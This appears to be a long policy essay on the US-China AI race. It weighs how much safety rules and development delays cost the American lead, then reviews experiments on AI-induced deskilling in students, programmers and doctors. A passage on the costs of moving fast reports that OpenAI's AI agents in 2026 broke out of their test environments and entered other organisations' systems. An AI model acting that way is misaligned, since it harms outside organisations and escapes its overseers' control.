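Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The documents leave little doubt that the United States and China are competing over AI, but they give much weaker support to the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence. A lobbyist who says that a particular safeguard would let China win is making a third claim, about the harm the safeguard would do, and Xi Jinping's speeches are not evidence for that.

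### Why a stated motive does not prove a cause

A politician who cites China when removing a protection may be acting because of China, or may have wanted to remove it anyway and found China the most persuasive reason to give. To show that rivalry caused the change, one would have to show that the protection would have survived without the rivalry.

It is doubtful that rivalry with China explains the repeal of Biden's order on AI. Republicans promised the repeal in their 2024 platform because the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The promise did not mention China. The Action Plan also relies on a January 2025 order that told agencies to cut regulation in every industry, including those with little or no Chinese competition. An administration with these views would probably have deregulated AI even without a Chinese rival.

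The Trump administration's chip policy also suggests that it does not believe a lead of a few months in AI would decide who ruled whom. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration let Nvidia resume selling one of its advanced AI chips to China in the summer of 2025, after the company's chief executive lobbied the president. Former officials from Trump's first term protested that this endangered America's lead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a television interview that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That strategy is coherent and might work, but a government that thought such a short lead was decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the means of closing the gap.

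In 2026 some AI companies that had warned of losing to China asked for an exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term refers to large companies trying to keep out smaller ones, so the government's objection was about domestic competition.

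A better test is to compare cases in which politicians faced the same rival and decided differently. China was as strong when the Senate rejected the moratorium as when the House passed it, and no weaker when Minnesota banned nudification tools than when Colorado narrowed its law on discrimination. The cases differed in who had the power to decide and whom the protection served. A president could quickly revoke his predecessor's order on his own, but he needed Congress or the courts to remove a state law. Protections for children and against sexual images had supporters in both parties, whereas rules against algorithmic discrimination had powerful opponents in one of them. If rivalry left governments no choice, these differences should have mattered much less.

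This comparison leaves out protections that nobody proposed. A state legislator who fears losing broadband money or being accused of helping China may never introduce a bill, and no public document will record that decision.

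## Estimates of what safeguards and delays cost in the AI race

Researchers have estimated how far the United States is ahead of China in AI and how much of that lead safeguards would use up. A legislator who hears that a safeguard would let China win can use these estimates to assess the claim. They come closest to measuring p, the added chance of falling behind, which a state has to weigh against the harm a safeguard prevents. They cover delays to new models and rules against catastrophes much better than rules on jobs, schools or privacy.

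### How far ahead the United States is

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading American companies on 3 December 2026. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Raschka counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a general index of ability.

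The gap had been only 64 days when Kimi came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no Chinese developer published anything better. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the date of measurement. DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

Several organisations have made similar comparisons using other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, presents its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, and *How far behind are open models?* pools results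 from 17 tests. Most of these sources compare open models with closed ones. The best open models have lately been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the comparisons also roughly measure the gap between the two countries.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
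| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of one Chinese model, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity skills of the same model | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Published tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Unpublished tests | 8 to 10 months |

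The most important difference in the table is probably between published and unpublished tests. Developers can train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. CAISI's results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model scored 91 per cent on a well-known set of published science questions, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but 42 per cent on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where Opus scored 61 per cent. However, both models scored close to the maximum on the science questions, so that test could not have shown much of a gap anyway.

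The same lead in months matters more when AI progresses faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so if open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. For work that takes a person less than eight hours, however, Mozilla finds that either kind of model is good enough.

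None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the American lead somewhat higher than most of the table does. He writes that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). On any of these figures, a year-long halt by the United States alone could use up the whole lead, while a rule that delayed companies by a few days would not.

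### How copying shortens a lead

Distillation is one reason the gap stays small. A developer puts difficult questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

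A distilled model does not acquire all the abilities of the model it is trained to imitate, and training it still takes advanced chips. Sources also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

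The more China's progress depends on distillation, the less a safeguard that delays American models shrinks the American lead. If half of a Chinese company's progress depends on learning from American models, delaying those models by 30 days shrinks the lead by only about 15 days. Distillation also makes racing less valuable. An American company that releases a model a month early lets its rivals start learning from it a month early, so the United States keeps only part of the gain while its citizens bear all of the domestic harm.

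Testing before release could help a leader stay ahead. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so outsiders cannot distil a new model while the company is only using and testing it internally, though they could still steal it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods. Parrack adds that the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a state. If so, a delay spent on better security may protect more of the lead than it uses up.

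### What safety rules cost in computing power

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the American blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much AI safety rules would affect the US position in the race. He began with computing power, or compute, and thought the United States had ten times as much as China. The main safety bills, including California's, required disclosure, whistleblower protections, and tests of whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

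To estimate the cost of testing, he looked at METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work, and guessed that they spent $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. A company would pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He compared this with $25 billion to $75 billion for training OpenAI's next major model, which puts testing at 0.03 to 0.1 per cent of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff time and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added another 1 per cent for rules that might come later, such as outside audits. If training costs 2 per cent more, a tenfold advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

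The arithmetic is right, but some of the inputs are weak. The 1 per cent is an informal guess by people in the industry, and the result depends heavily on the guess about training costs. For a company that spends $1 billion on a model, $25 million would be 2.5 per cent, so rules of this kind are much cheaper if they apply only to the largest developers.

Alexander also thought that ten times as much compute would give a lead of one to two years. The measured gaps are much shorter, perhaps because of copying, or because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. But if every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a rule that causes a 2 per cent loss of compute uses up a little under 1 per cent of the lead from a tenfold advantage, however long that lead is. That is three to six days of a lead of one to two years, or about one day of a four-month lead.

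More recent figures hardly change the result. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and losing 2 per cent of it would reduce that ratio to 8.8. He also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. These estimates imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so losing 2 per cent of compute would slow research by about 1 per cent, or less than four days a year.

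Alexander concedes that enough rules could still add up. Ten rules that each raised the cost of training by 10 per cent would at least double that cost and reduce the ninefold advantage to 4.5-fold or less, but no legislature has proposed anything close to that.

Chip sales would reduce the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that selling advanced American chips to China would cut the US computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. Using his own conversion from compute to time, he estimates that this would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months, compared with three to six days for the safety rules. The US government let Nvidia resume some sales in 2025, but announced further limits on China's access to chips in November 2026, according to AsiaOne.

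Some safety rules might lengthen the American lead over China. The California law requires developers to describe how they stop outsiders from stealing unreleased models, and Alexander thinks that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. He concludes that it is too early to say whether safety rules slow the United States relative to China or speed it up.

### Rules on jobs, schools and privacy

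Alexander's estimate covers rules against catastrophes, whereas most of the harms on Bellafiore's list come from everyday use. Alexander says the two kinds of rule work differently. A testing requirement applies to a handful of companies with enormous budgets. Colorado's original AI discrimination law, since replaced, would have applied to every school, hospital and business that used AI to make important decisions. Alexander expected the paperwork required by such a law to deter some of them from using AI and to favour large companies with good lawyers. He gives no figure for these effects, and more chips would not necessarily offset them.

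How much a domestic safeguard weakens a country's position in the AI race depends on what it restricts. A ban on chatbots in primary schools would not restrict the training of new models, but the companies would lose customers, and with them some revenue and user data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the contest between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability, and that closed companies may pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. If a ban reduced the companies' revenue by 5 per cent, an invented figure that is probably too high, and they cut their compute by the same share, a ninefold advantage in compute would fall to about 8.6-fold.

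Rules on employment could set a country back more. If employers had to consult their workers before automating a job, or pay to retrain them, some would adopt AI more slowly, which would delay the economic benefits. Privacy rules can weaken a country's position by keeping useful data from developers and by forbidding surveillance that the government wants for its own purposes. Any such rule affects the race only to the extent that it goes beyond what China already requires, and China already requires a good deal concerning chatbots and children.

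### Anthropic's six weeks

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic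 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Six weeks is nearly half of Raschka's 93 days, but the decision may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates a median delay of two to three days, using the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the eventual training run can use any better methods its researchers find in that time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

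A slowdown of two to three days is reassuring for anyone worried about China. It also means the delay does little to slow AI down, so its value depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could be valuable even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date.

The same forecasts show how a short delay can compound. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. During the wait, researchers have to use the previous model, so the next one arrives later, and the one after that later still. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model forward to superintelligence ("ASI") in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and their results follow on from Lifland's.

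| Wait before each new model may assist AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

(Lifland gives a single figure of about two months for the first milestone across the whole range from 60 to 90 days.)

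A delay of 126 days is longer than the 93-day gap, so if the 60-day wait applied only to American companies and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China could get there first. It is doubtful that they could keep it up, because they would have less compute and would have to wait longer for American models to learn from. Still, the objection that small delays compound holds for this kind of rule, though not for a rule on children's chatbots.

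Commentators disagree about whether the United States has time to wait. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the objection in its title. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks that both the wait and the lead are too short. In his view, making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, so the United States should pause and try hard to reach an agreement with China. If China refused, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing.

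Moving fast can also cause delays. Parrack lists the consequences for OpenAI in 2026 after its AI agents broke out of their test environments and got into other organisations' systems: forced pauses, a cancelled release and the need to notify more than 100 organisations. Together with failed training runs, these setbacks delayed the company by weeks to months, perhaps longer than a careful competitor would have lost by waiting. The comparison rests largely on one company's experience in one year, but it is a reason not to assume that every safeguard slows a state down.

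### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

Anthropic could delay its own model without anyone else's permission. A joint delay would set each company back less, because none would lose ground to the others, but competition law is an obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

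American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Companies that slow down independently don't break this law, and courts usually want evidence of an agreement, which public statements alone may not provide. But even a weak case gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a delay with rivals. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

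A law that imposed the same wait on every American company would mostly remove this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. The lawsuit therefore has little bearing on whether the United States as a whole can safely hold back, but it does make holding back depend more on Congress, which has so far passed no such law.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

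All of these estimates measure who builds the best model first. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why people discuss models so much more than manufacturing, energy, logistics and deployment. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

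Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, throughout their economies than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, German firms led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial economy because its manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and its colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, which led to the creation of SEMATECH. But American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never became the leading economy.

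According to Ding, this process takes decades, so a three-month lead with a new model should matter very little. But his evidence comes from a few cases of economic leadership, and it may not apply to AI if using AI to build its successors lets a small lead grow.

Ding and Alexander disagree about which country has the advantage in applying AI. Alexander expects China to do best at applications, because it already leads in much of advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections. Ding argued in a 2023 article that China is much weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. China's success in manufacturing supports Alexander's view, but it doesn't guarantee that hospitals, offices and small firms will adopt AI equally well.

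If Ding is right, a country loses little ground by delaying the newest models but could lose much more through rules that discourage businesses from using AI. The race is then a stronger reason to avoid badly designed rules on employment or automated decisions, but a weaker reason to oppose protecting education, because the countries that succeeded in Ding's account needed many people with the skills to put a technology to use. A country whose students relied on AI and never learned those skills would be harming both its citizens and its position in the race.

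Public distrust may also slow the adoption of AI, in which case some safeguards would speed adoption up. In 2013, England's health service began planning a central research database of patients' records from family doctors. Many patients and doctors felt that nobody had properly explained who would see the records, more than a million people opted out, and the government scrapped the scheme in 2016. Stronger privacy protections from the start might have saved it. In the United States, the research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion worth of data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025, although residents often object more to noise and electricity bills than to AI.

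Distrust has the most effect where people can refuse to cooperate. Patients can withhold their records and towns can reject a building. But employees usually have to use the software their employer buys, and many people use chatbots they don't entirely trust. A rule that reassured patients might therefore speed up the use of AI in medicine, while the same rule in an office might only add paperwork.

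## Experiments on whether AI use weakens skills

The United States and China both want populations that are good at using AI, and both have turned to their schools to achieve this. Whether this makes either country stronger depends on how pupils use the technology. Pupils gain a skill by learning how a chatbot works and when it goes wrong, but they may fail to learn several other skills if they get it to do their homework.

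On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, so that the country "remains a global leader in this technological revolution". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), gives the aim as maintaining "America's global dominance". The order set up a task force and a national competition for students. It also told the education secretary to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI tutoring and teaching materials, and to prioritise AI in teacher-training grants. It called for research on AI in education but didn't require anyone to check whether pupils who use AI can still do the work without it.

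China's school programme began that September. Beijing's schools must teach at least eight hours of AI a year and Hangzhou's at least ten, according to *From robots to reality* (Gong, 2025), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN that links the lessons to the national "AI+" strategy. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (2025) lists the Chinese government's reasons as the digital economy, industrial upgrading and the country's capacity to innovate.

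But China's guidelines also restrict AI in schools. Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, and teachers may not let AI take over their core duties, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools* says one aim is to keep pupils from depending too much on technology. So a government can treat AI education as part of a national contest and still limit what children do with AI. Eight hours a year is less than 15 minutes a week in term time, and pupils can learn about AI without handing any work over to it.

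### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer needing it

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it. A doctor who has lost the ability to find growths unaided may regain it with practice. A pupil who has always had a chatbot solve equations has no earlier skill to regain, and may not know what is missing.

Weaker skills do little harm if nobody needs them any more. Typing has reduced the need for neat handwriting, and calculators have reduced the need for long division. Most people would accept both trades. A test that finds people are worse at a task without AI therefore can't show by itself that they are worse off. That also depends on whether they will have to do the task without AI, and whether they need the skill to learn something else or to notice when the AI is wrong.

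### Pupils who never learned the maths

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils different kinds of help with maths. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat an exam on similar problems without help.

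The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Some also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutoring version of the same model, instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had given it the correct answer and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
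|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or 5.4 points out of 100. Pupils seem to have copied its answers without working through them. They most often asked it for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. If they had been studying its solutions, its reasoning errors should have lowered their scores on the matching exam questions, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign of that. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

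The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but did not noticeably change exam scores. Given the margin of error, its true effect on the exam could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. This is good evidence that it avoided most of the harm, but not that students learned more maths with it than with a textbook.

The trial took place in one school. Pupils sat each exam straight after practising, so the trial measures how much they got out of a practice session, not how much maths they knew a year later. The chatbot is also out of date. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would make it more useful to pupils who read its explanations but also more tempting to copy from.

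### Programmers who finished the task

Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because those working without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

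The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly all the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
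| Had it find and fix their errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 per cent on the quiz, about the same as the programmers who had no AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent. So almost all of the loss was among people who let the assistant do their thinking. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked it questions may have been more motivated or more skilled from the start. The groups are also very small, and the quiz came minutes after the task.

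Programmers in 2026 are more likely to use an agent, which edits the code itself, than an assistant that answers questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent, while others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built a better game in less time but understood much less of their own code. All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot, and the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared.

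No group worked without AI, so the experiment compares two ways of using it. Among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming handed in work as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less. An employer or examiner who judged them only by the finished game would not have seen this difference in understanding.

### Trials in which people learned more

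Other trials found that AI improved what people could do without it. Fan (2026) collects the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everybody under supervision without it. Those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. The gain was 0.98 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 84th.

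Experiments that found harm are just as easy to find. Across several trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after using AI, enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

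Fan argues that the outcome depends on whether the person or the assistant does the mental work. People learn partly through effort, such as recalling a fact or correcting their own mistakes, so they learn less when an assistant removes that effort. This explanation fits nearly all of these results, but no trial has tested it directly, because researchers can control which tool people use but not how they think. The published gains are probably too large. A pooled analysis of AI in maths teaching found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and in a review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

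### Doctors who already had the skill

It is harder to show that people lose a skill they have used for decades. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI only on some days.

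The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned to find adenomas before they started using AI. One possible reason for the drop is that people look around less when they expect a machine to point things out. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on.

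The Polish study compared two periods and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American specialists, that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

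A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after it. Their gain between the first and last periods disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors had also had well over a year of extra practice by the last period, which could have hidden some deskilling.

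Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If this explains the different results, the decline is a temporary habit of looking less carefully that wears off once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure hospitals that give up AI, but few will. Regular practice also did not prevent the decline in Poland, where the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided after AI was introduced.

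Patients may still be better off overall. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. Deskilling could explain part of that difference if the doctors in the comparison groups had grown used to AI, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

In some tasks, human skill may be becoming obsolete. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. They scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In cases like these, doctors' unaided reasoning gave patients little protection, and losing it might do them little harm. But the review also describes experiments in which doctors reading scans did much worse when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion. A hospital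 that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs doctors who can make the diagnosis without it.

### When a country loses as well as a person

A person who loses a skill may lose income, independence or a source of pride. The country loses little if plenty of other people still have the skill, or if machines do the work reliably. It starts to suffer when a whole generation lacks a skill that some people still need to have.

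Checking AI's work is the clearest example of a skill that AI use may weaken. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that 64.2 per cent of surveyed software developers named skill degradation as a problem with AI tools, though this was their impression rather than a measurement. About 90 per cent said they always or often checked AI-written code, and more did so by reading the code (78.1 per cent) than by running automated tests (46 per cent). Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in reading code well enough to find errors. Developers could therefore keep checking as often as before but catch fewer errors.

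A country may also have to manage without AI for a while because of a cyberattack, a war or a foreign supplier that cuts it off. This is a bigger danger for countries that rent their AI from American or Chinese companies than for the United States and China. Skills build on one another, so someone who never learned algebra and decides at 25 to become an engineer has to go back and learn it first. If employers also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn on the job. Fan notes that for two centuries societies have recovered from technological change mainly by educating the next generation for the new work. A technology that interfered with learning itself would make that recovery harder.

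Deskilling of this kind counts against Bellafiore's argument. He treats domestic harm as something a state accepts in exchange for national strength, but a country whose engineers can't check their machines has suffered the harm and become weaker. In the game models, deskilling adds to h, the harm at home, and also reduces L, the advantage a state gets from racing alone. Even a government that cared only about power would therefore have a reason to prevent it, and a stronger one if Ding is right about the importance of spreading technology widely.

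This reply to Bellafiore has two limits. First, the difference between the two sides is what matters in a rivalry, so if American and Chinese pupils both miss out on the same skills, neither country falls behind the other. The United States would fall behind if its children relied on chatbots while China's limits on primary pupils' use of them worked. Second, people may gain a skill that makes up for some of those they lose. Among the developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), working well with AI appeared to be a separate ability that seniority did not reliably predict, and one participant's employer already considered it in hiring. But Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worries people who use AI as a crutch will never build the basic skills they need to use it effectively.

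Bellafiore's argument holds up best for skills the state no longer needs. Suppose AI becomes so reliable that a country can run its hospitals, write its software and design its weapons even if nobody there understands how. Its people could then become as helpless as he fears without making the state any weaker. A rival's progress would give the state a reason to accept this loss of skills, unless people could keep them without slowing the country down.

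### A different tool at almost no cost in speed

The Turkish trial suggests that schools can sometimes avoid harming pupils' skills without using less AI. The plain chatbot and the tutoring version ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. The plain chatbot lowered pupils' exam scores by 5.4 points, while the tutoring version lowered them by almost nothing, even though pupils sent it more messages. At least some of the harm therefore came from how the tool behaved.

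The safeguard condition's p is close to zero here, because telling a classroom chatbot to give hints does not delay the next model. The safeguard mainly took teachers' time, since they had to write out solutions and likely mistakes for each of 57 practice problems. A current model could probably draft most of that material.

Withholding answers is not always the best design. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, students who received only reflection questions often did not act on them. Specific instructions roughly tripled the odds that students would revise their work, and combining instructions with questions did better still.

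A larger difficulty is that people may not want the version that teaches them. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they said they understood their code less well. The Turkish pupils couldn't open another website because a teacher and a member of staff were watching. At home, they could switch to a competitor's chatbot if a company limited the help its own gave. Schools can choose their own tools, but for homework the safeguard probably requires either a rule covering every popular chatbot or more supervised assessment.

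### From a few sessions to a whole childhood

These trials were far too short to show what happens to children who have AI from their first year at school to their first job. The Turkish pupils used it for four sessions and the programmers for about half an hour. Small losses could build up, since a pupil who half-learns fractions will struggle with algebra. They could also shrink, as teachers change their lessons and pupils find out in exams that copying doesn't work. A short trial can't show which will happen, so extrapolating from its result to twelve years of schooling would be guesswork.

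Fan summarises the nearest thing to larger-scale evidence, a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones, as one would expect if they were handing the work to AI and learning less. But the researchers could not assign ChatGPT to some students and keep it from others, so other changes in the same years may have contributed.

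Comparison groups are also getting harder to find. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. A trial lasting years would have the same problem on a larger scale, and the chatbot it tested would be as outdated by the end as GPT-4 is now.

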